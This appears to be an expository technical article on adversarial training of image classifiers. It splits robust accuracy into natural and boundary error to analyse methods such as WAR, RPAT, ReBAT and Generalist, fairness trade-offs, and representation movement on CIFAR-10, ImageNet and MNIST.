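Whatever the reason that wider networks do better with larger weights, finding the best weight takes a lot of computing time. Wu and colleagues therefore proposed Width Adjusted Regularization (WAR), which adjusts the weight while a wide network trains. The idea is to keep the ratio between the natural loss and the stability term near the value that worked best in a thin network. It runs as follows:

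1. Train a thin network with several weights, find the one with the best robust accuracy, and record the ratio of natural loss to stability term at the end of training. Call this ratio $\zeta$.
2. Start training the wide network with a weight of zero.
3. Attack each training image, and compute its natural loss and the increase in loss under attack.
4. Add $0.1 \times (\zeta - \text{current ratio})$ to the weight, but never let it fall below zero.
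5. Update the network with the new weight and return to step 3.

With a widen factor of 0.5, the best weight was 6 and $\zeta$ was 30. If the ratio in the wide network is 25, the stability term is too large compared with the natural loss, so the weight rises by 0.5. If the ratio is 32, the weight falls by 0.2.

The table compares WAR with using a weight of 6 and with trying all six weights. Training time is in GPU hours and, for WAR, includes 18 hours spent on the thin network. Robust accuracy is measured under PGD.

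| Width | Weight 6 | Best of six weights | WAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.81% | 48.01% (weight 9, 72 hours) | 48.06% (weight 9.12, 30 hours) |
| 5 | 54.45% | 55.61% (weight 12, 120 hours) | 55.62% (weight 14.37, 38 hours) |
| 10 | 54.18% | 56.43% (weight 18, 192 hours) | 56.46% (weight 16.43, 50 hours) |

WAR matched the manual search at all three widths and took about a quarter of the time at width 10. Its advantage of up to 0.05 points in robust accuracy is too small to be meaningful. The method assumes that the best ratio is roughly the same at every width. The results support this assumption for WideResNets on CIFAR-10, but Wu and colleagues don't derive it from their theory.

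They also compared WAR with published networks under AutoAttack. These are results from 2021.

| Network | Extra unlabelled images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, WideResNet-34-10 | No | 53.08% |
| WAR, WideResNet-34-10 | No | 54.73% |
| Robust self-training, WideResNet-28-10 | Yes | 59.53% |
| WAR, WideResNet-28-10 | Yes | 60.02% |
| WAR, WideResNet-28-20 | Yes | 61.84% |

The best of these was still below the 66 percent that Zhang and Evans cited that year for the leading robust network.

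The gain of 1.65 points over TRADES can't all be credited to the weight. Wu and colleagues took the TRADES score of 53.08 percent from the AutoAttack leaderboard. Zhang and colleagues' code page lists the same score for the network they released for download, so that network wasn't retrained on Wu and colleagues' schedule, which reduces the learning rate faster and was meant to prevent overfitting. The page also gives the network's epsilon as 0.031, slightly less than 8/255, but this difference is so small that it would hardly affect the score.

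The four separate attacks allow a fairer comparison because they were run on networks that Wu and colleagues trained themselves with different regularization weights. At width 10, raising the weight from 6 to 18 improved accuracy under these attacks by 0.4 to 2.1 points. The AutoAttack comparison also omits natural accuracy, so it doesn't show how much of WAR's gain came from lower boundary error or how much natural accuracy was lost.

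## What the split shows in training runs and published models

Researchers who train robust networks often record natural and robust accuracy after every epoch, and many papers report both for the finished network. Readers can use these two numbers to calculate boundary error and stability among correct predictions without a new experiment. The results show whether a change in robust accuracy reflects a change in correct classification, in stability, or in both, but they reveal the cause only if the networks differ in a single respect.

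### Robust overfitting

Robust accuracy on test images often peaks partway through adversarial training and then falls, even as it keeps rising on the training images. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter studied this problem, called robust overfitting, in 2020.

Wu and colleagues plotted natural accuracy, robust accuracy and stability while TRADES networks trained on CIFAR-10, to find out why robust accuracy falls late in training. They used the original TRADES schedule, which divides the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) by ten after the 75th epoch and again after the 90th. They conclude that the fall comes mainly from falling stability, not from natural accuracy. They plot the fall in robust accuracy but don't state its size.

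Stability fell throughout training. An untrained network that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable, and it has to lose some stability to learn anything, so falling stability alone is not a sign of overfitting. Early in training, natural accuracy rises fast enough that robust accuracy also rises, despite the loss of stability.

If robust accuracy falls while natural accuracy holds steady or rises, boundary error must rise by at least as much, and stability among correct predictions must fall. The conclusion about the late fall therefore doesn't need a stability curve. The curve may not be independent evidence either. If nearly all mistakes count as stable in it, as they seem to in Wu and colleagues' other figures, it must fall whenever robust accuracy falls and natural accuracy doesn't.

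These totals don't show what happened to individual images. Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly at its peak, 500 of them robustly, and later classifies 800 correctly but only 470 robustly. An attack may now succeed on 30 images that used to be robust. Or the network may have started to misclassify those 30 while learning to classify 30 others correctly but not stably. Telling these cases apart requires the results for each image at both points in training.

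Changing how a network is trained gives better evidence about the cause of overfitting. Wu and colleagues found much less overfitting when they added the 500,000 unlabelled images from robust self-training. This fits the large gap in stability between training and test images that Zhai and colleagues had measured, and suggests that the network learns to be stable around particular training images.

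### Later explanations

*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) describes several later ideas about what goes wrong. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues argue that the network memorises hard perturbed images, which are unsuited to fully confident labels. Tianlong Chen and colleagues make the network's outputs and weights smoother, partly by averaging the weights from many training steps. Yifei Wang and colleagues treat training as a game between the network's trainer and the attacker, and blame an imbalance between them. Their method, ReBAT, either restrains the trainer or strengthens the attack.

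Any of these problems could make predictions on new images less stable, so the finding about stability doesn't favour one explanation over another.

Two of the remedies change the learning rate schedule. Wu and colleagues start at 0.1 and halve the rate every epoch after the 75th, so it falls below 0.001 within seven epochs and the network soon almost stops changing. ReBAT halves the rate at each of two drops instead of dividing it by ten, so a rate of 0.1 ends at 0.025. Both schedules avoid the usual schedule's long period at about 0.01. But ReBAT also averages the network's weights, so we can't tell from its results how much the schedule contributes.

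Wang and Liu report results for the best and last versions of networks trained with their method, RPAT, and with RPAT++, which combines RPAT and ReBAT. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack and boundary error calculated by subtraction.

| Network | Version | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, PGD with RPAT | Best | 58.22% | 24.88% | 33.34% |
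| | Last | 58.58% | 24.23% | 34.35% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD with RPAT | Best | 83.20% | 48.00% | 35.20% |
| | Last | 82.99% | 47.60% | 35.39% |
| CIFAR-10, RPAT++ | Best | 82.63% | 51.00% | 31.63% |
| | Last | 82.76% | 50.71% | 32.05% |

In the first and third networks, natural accuracy rises slightly, so higher boundary error accounts for the whole loss of robust accuracy. In the second, higher natural error accounts for about half of the loss. These losses are all under 0.7 points, but they don't measure robust overfitting in ordinary adversarial training, because ReBAT is designed to prevent it and the two networks without ReBAT trained for only ten epochs after the learning rate first dropped.

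### Nine published networks

Wu and colleagues also tested nine published robust networks with PGD and plotted natural accuracy, stability and robust accuracy for each. They describe three patterns:

- Hypersphere embedding, which rescales the features and weights in a network's last layer to a fixed length, mainly helps stability.
- Pretraining, which starts from weights learned on other images, mainly helps natural accuracy and slightly reduces stability.
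- Robust self-training improves both.

They take the last result as evidence that natural accuracy and stability can improve together.

The small loss of stability from pretraining could come from overcounting stable mistakes. If the same share $q$ of mistakes is stable in two networks, the differences between them satisfy

$$\Delta S = \Delta R - q\,\Delta A.$$

Suppose pretraining raises natural accuracy by 3 points and robust accuracy by 2. If the attack leaves every mistake unchanged, $q$ is 1 and measured stability falls by 1 point. But if only a quarter of mistakes are stable, true stability rises by 1.25 points.

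The result for robust self-training is more certain. In Carmon and colleagues' own test, the method raised natural accuracy by 5.2 points and robust accuracy by 8.4. If $q$ is the same in both networks, stability rises by at least 3.2 points, whatever the value of $q$.

That test also used a single architecture, but in the 2021 AutoAttack results that Wu and colleagues list, the hypersphere network is a WideResNet-34-20, twice as wide as the TRADES network. If the plot shows this wider network, its greater stability can't be attributed to hypersphere embedding alone.

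### Natural and robust accuracy in 2025

Those 2021 results omit natural accuracy, so their robust accuracy can't be split. Two papers from 2025 report both natural accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Wang and Liu compare methods on CIFAR-10, and *Generalist++*, by Wang, Mo and colleagues, reports results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The perturbation limit is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

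| Dataset and network | Training | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Stability among correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | MMA | 87.80% | 43.10% | 49.1% |
| | Weight averaging | 87.66% | 52.65% | 60.1% |
| | AWP | 85.63% | 53.32% | 62.3% |
| | ReBAT | 85.25% | 54.78% | 64.3% |
| | RPAT++ | 86.76% | 54.97% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | Generalist | 91.03% | 52.91% | 58.1% |
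| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Fast, one-step | 55.62% | 26.24% | 47.2% |
| | Standard adversarial | 64.02% | 34.96% | 54.6% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | Generalist | 68.92% | 39.60% | 57.5% |

MMA varies the perturbation limit between images to maximise their distance from the decision boundary. The network trained with MMA has nearly the same natural accuracy as the one trained with weight averaging, so the 9.6-point gap in robust accuracy comes almost entirely from a difference in prediction stability.

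On CIFAR-10, RPAT++ has a natural error of 13.2 percent and a boundary error of 31.8 percent, so most of its failures are on inputs it classifies correctly until an attack changes the prediction. The best ImageNet network has a natural error of 31.1 percent and a boundary error of 29.3 percent, so more than half of its failures happen without an attack.

For the two ImageNet ResNet-50s, the share of the robustness gain attributed to stability depends on whether the calculation adds errors or multiplies rates. Standard adversarial training gives 8.7 points more robust accuracy than the one-step version. When errors are added, natural accuracy appears to explain nearly all of this gain, because natural error is 8.4 points lower and boundary error only 0.3 points lower. When natural accuracy is instead multiplied by stability among correct predictions, the higher natural accuracy would have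 added only 4.0 points if stability had stayed at 47.2 percent, and the other 4.8 come from greater stability.

### What RPAT improves

On CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, a smaller network, ReBAT has 82.09 percent natural accuracy and 50.72 percent robust accuracy, and RPAT++ has 82.63 and 51.00 percent. Stability among correct predictions is 61.8 percent for ReBAT and 61.7 percent for RPAT++, so by either calculation the gain in robust accuracy comes from correct classification. The gain is very small, at 28 of the 10,000 test images.

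On WideResNet-34-10, RPAT++ has 1.5 points higher natural accuracy than ReBAT but only 0.2 points higher robust accuracy, and its correct predictions are slightly less stable than ReBAT's.

Wang and Liu also trained against a stronger adversary, using a ReBAT option that raises the perturbation limit to 10/255 after the learning rate first drops. They still tested at 8/255.

| PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust accuracy |
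|---|---|---|---|
| ReBAT | 17.91% | 31.37% | 50.72% |
| ReBAT, stronger adversary | 22.43% | 26.66% | 50.91% |
| RPAT++ | 17.37% | 31.63% | 51.00% |
| RPAT++, stronger adversary | 20.75% | 28.00% | 51.25% |

The stronger adversary hardly changes robust accuracy, but it lowers boundary error by 3 to 5 points and raises natural error by about the same amount. It may not have stabilised any predictions, since boundary error also falls when a network starts to misclassify images it had classified correctly but unstably. Wang and Liu don't report stability over all inputs, which would show whether predictions became more stable overall.

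They advise against the stronger adversary because it lowers the average of natural and robust accuracy, from 66.4 to 64.2 percent for ReBAT. This average gives full credit for each robust image and half credit for each image that is correct but unstable. That weighting might suit someone who expects few attacks better than someone who expects many.

### Over-learned failures

To explain the trade-off between natural and robust accuracy, Wang and Liu tested an assumption made in many earlier papers, that networks fail under attack on images they haven't learned well enough. They measured how much an attack changed a ResNet-18's logits, using the mean squared difference between the logits for the original and perturbed images. In an ordinary network, the logits changed more on images that the network misclassified after perturbation than on images it classified correctly. In a PGD-trained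 network, they changed less on the misclassified images.

They conclude that adversarial training over-learns the failures. It makes the network ignore perturbations to these images, so the images provide little information about where to put the decision boundary.

However, they sort images by the label after the attack, so their failures combine boundary errors with natural errors, which are images the network already misclassified. For a PGD-trained ResNet-18 with 82.92 percent natural accuracy and 50.61 percent accuracy under PGD, natural errors would make up about 35 percent of the failures. If many of these are stable errors whose logits hardly move, they could lower the average logit change across all failures. Measuring the logits separately for robust images, correct but unstable images, and misclassified images would show whether the effect remains.

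A small change in the logits can change even a correct prediction if the correct class has only a narrow lead. Wang and Liu recognise this and argue that the boundary is too close to the failures.

RPAT tries to make the logits change at an even rate between the original image $x$ and the perturbed image $x'$. It takes a point between them, $\tilde x = x + \alpha(x'-x)$, and uses the loss

$$-\log p_y(x') + \lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}\!\left(\frac{z(\tilde x)-z(x)}{\alpha},\ \frac{z(x')-z(\tilde x)}{1-\alpha}\right),$$

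where $z$ is the list of logits and MSE is the mean squared difference. The usual settings are $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, which makes $\tilde x$ the midpoint.

Suppose the logit for "cat" falls from 3.0 on the original photograph to 1.0 on the perturbed one. If it is 2.0 at the midpoint, the second term is zero for that logit. If it is 2.8, the fall is steeper in the second half, and the squared difference is 10.24. A steady fall from 3.0 to −3.0 would also have no penalty. The second term therefore penalises unevenness rather than instability, so the first term has to keep the perturbed prediction correct.

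Their theorem has the same limitation. It bounds the network's steepest slope by the steepest slope at the original images plus a small allowance for change along the perturbation, but it doesn't ensure that the slope at the original images is small.

Adding RPAT to different methods doesn't consistently improve either correctness or stability. The table shows the changes in points on CIFAR-10, calculated from results under AutoAttack. The first four rows are for a ResNet-18 and the last is for a PreActResNet-18.

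| Method before adding RPAT | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | −0.28 | −0.98 | +1.26 |
| TRADES | −0.35 | +0.50 | −0.15 |
| MART | +2.49 | −2.82 | +0.33 |
| Consistency regularization | −0.70 | −0.56 | +1.26 |
| ReBAT | −0.54 | +0.26 | +0.28 |

RPAT mainly reduces boundary error when added to PGD, and natural error when added to ReBAT. With MART, it lowers boundary error slightly more than it raises natural error. The results are averages over three training runs, but Wang and Liu don't report how much the runs varied, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

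### Training for two aims separately

TRADES and RPAT combine two aims in a single loss. Generalist, the method in the *Generalist++* paper, gives each aim its own network. In the version for natural and robust accuracy, it works as follows:

1. Train one network on unaltered images and another, with the same architecture, on PGD images. Each can have its own learning rate and other settings.
2. After every update, average the two networks' weights, and move a third network's weights 0.1 percent of the way towards this average.
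3. From epoch 75 on, periodically copy the third network's weights back into the other two, so that they don't drift too far apart.
4. Keep only the third network at the end.

The finished network is no larger than an ordinary one. The two aims don't correspond to correctness and stability, because the second network learns to classify perturbed images correctly, which requires both, and no network is trained for stability alone.

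Another way to combine the same two aims is to train one network on the average of the natural and adversarial losses. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this gives 87.34 percent natural accuracy and 40.06 percent robust accuracy, compared with 89.09 and 46.07 percent for Generalist. Generalist's natural error is 1.8 points lower and its boundary error is 4.3 points lower.

Separating the aims may not explain Generalist's results, because Generalist also averages weights over time. Wang and Liu list a WideResNet-34-10 trained with PGD and weight averaging that has 87.66 percent natural accuracy and 52.65 percent robust accuracy. Compared with that network, the Generalist WideResNet-32-10 in the earlier table has 3.4 points less natural error but 3.1 points more boundary error, so its robust accuracy is only 0.3 points higher. The comparison is rough because the networks differ slightly in depth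 and in their training, but it suggests that much of Generalist's robustness could come from averaging. Comparing Generalist with a jointly trained network that uses the same averaging could separate the two effects.

### Errors by group and class

Overall figures can hide large differences between groups. In *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) split robust error into natural and boundary error to study the effect of making natural error more equal across groups. They consider a model fair if each group's error rate is close to the overall rate. During training, they penalize differences between each group's average loss and the overall average.

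They first analyse a problem with one number as input and two equally common classes, which are also the groups. The negative class has mean $\mu_-$ and standard deviation 1, and the positive class has a higher mean $\mu_+$ and a larger standard deviation $K$. The classifier answers "positive" above a threshold. The two groups have equal error rates when the threshold is

$$\theta_{\text{fair}} = \mu_- + \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{K+1}.$$

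Let the means be 0 and 3, let $K$ be 2, and let an attacker move an input by up to 0.5. Their formulas then give these thresholds, from which the errors follow:

| Threshold | Natural error, negative / positive | Boundary error, negative / positive | Average natural error | Average boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates, 1.00 | 15.9% / 15.9% | 15.0% / 6.8% | 15.9% | 10.9% |
| Lowest natural error, 1.42 | 7.8% / 21.5% | 10.1% / 8.0% | 14.6% | 9.0% |
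| Lowest robust error, 1.74 | 4.1% / 26.4% | 6.7% / 8.8% | 15.3% | 7.7% |

Equalising natural error moves the threshold towards the negative class, where inputs are densely packed, so more of them are close enough to the threshold for an attacker to change their predictions. Minimising robust error moves it the other way. Tran and colleagues prove that this ordering holds whenever epsilon and $K$ are not too large.

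In this example, giving both classes equal natural error also leaves a large gap in their boundary error, which someone who checked only natural error would miss. An attacker can change correct predictions on 15.0 percent of negative inputs but only 6.8 percent of positive ones, a wider gap than with the most accurate threshold.

Tran and colleagues then tested image networks on UTKFace, a dataset of face photographs, with ethnicity as both the label and the protected group. They note that predicting such traits from faces is flawed and ethically troubling, and use the task only as a demonstration. Networks trained with the fairness penalty had higher natural error than those trained without it, and boundary error up to 9 percent larger. The researchers varied the penalty's weight while keeping the dataset and architecture the same, so this is better evidence that the penalty caused the increases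 than a comparison of published networks would be. But they used a one-step attack with a random start, which probably misses some unstable predictions.

One suggestion is to limit the loss on any one input. The ramp loss is the hinge loss capped at 1, so a badly misclassified input with $f(x)y = -5$ has a loss of 1 instead of 6. Extreme mistakes then affect the decision boundary less, and fair networks trained this way were less vulnerable.

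Without a fairness penalty, adversarial training can create differences in error between classes. In *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020), Han Xu and colleagues propose Fair Robust Learning, which aims to keep each class's errors from exceeding the average. The method controls natural error and boundary error separately, using a KL term like the one in TRADES for boundary error.

A limit on robust error alone would treat two classes the same even if one needed better classification and the other more stable predictions.

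### Changes inside the network

Stability measures only whether an attack changes the predicted label. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) measured how far attacks move a network's internal representation of an image, the values in its last hidden layer. They trained 48 small networks on 1,000 MNIST images. Three were trained normally, and each of the other 45 was trained against one of three single-step attacks at one of five strengths.

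The attacks differ in how they scale the gradient. FGSM changes every pixel by the full epsilon. The attack labeled l-infinity changes only the most sensitive pixel by epsilon and the others by less, so it is much weaker at the same nominal strength. At the second-highest strength tested, the average FGSM perturbation had a Euclidean length of 1.33, compared with 0.32 for the l-infinity attack.

They compared movement with the accuracy gap, which is natural accuracy minus accuracy under attack, or boundary error as measured by that attack. These are the gaps at the same strength:

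| Training | Gap under the network's own training attack | Gap under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 59.7 points |
| FGSM | 18.6 points | 18.6 points |
| l2 | 22.0 points | 23.1 points |
| l-infinity | 8.9 points | 37.8 points |

Ismalej and colleagues present a disagreement between accuracy and geometry that, as they acknowledge, comes mostly from testing each network on a different attack. When each of the three defended types is tested on its own attack, the l-infinity network looks the most robust, yet its representations move the furthest. When all three are tested under FGSM, the l-infinity network also has the largest gap, as it does under each of the three attacks at this strength and at the strengths directly above and below it.

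Even when the test is the same, movement and boundary error can fall by different proportions. At the highest strength, FGSM training lowered the gap under FGSM from 85.6 to 32.6 points, while l-infinity training lowered it only to 72.1. The average movement, as a fraction of the typical distance between two images, was 0.414 for ordinary training, 0.206 for FGSM training and 0.300 for l-infinity training. L-infinity training thus achieved more than half of FGSM training's reduction in movement but only about a quarter of its reduction in the gap, because the representations often still moved far enough to change the label.

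Label stability can miss differences in how far an attack moves a network's output. Suppose an attack lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.99 to 0.98 in one network and from 0.99 to 0.51 in another. Both predictions are stable, but a slightly stronger attack would probably change the second. Measuring the movement could reveal this weakness, although movement is harmless if it doesn't bring the image closer to the decision boundary.

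The measured movement also depends on the method. Ismalej and colleagues compress the 64 values in the hidden layer to three coordinates with M-PHATE, a method for visualising how representations change, then check whether the original image is still among the ten nearest neighbours of its perturbed version. At the second-highest strength, it was still among them for an average of 55 percent of images in the l-infinity network. With the uncompressed values, the figure was 87 percent even in the undefended network under FGSM, the strongest of the three attacks. Some of the apparent disruption may therefore come from the compression rather than the attack.
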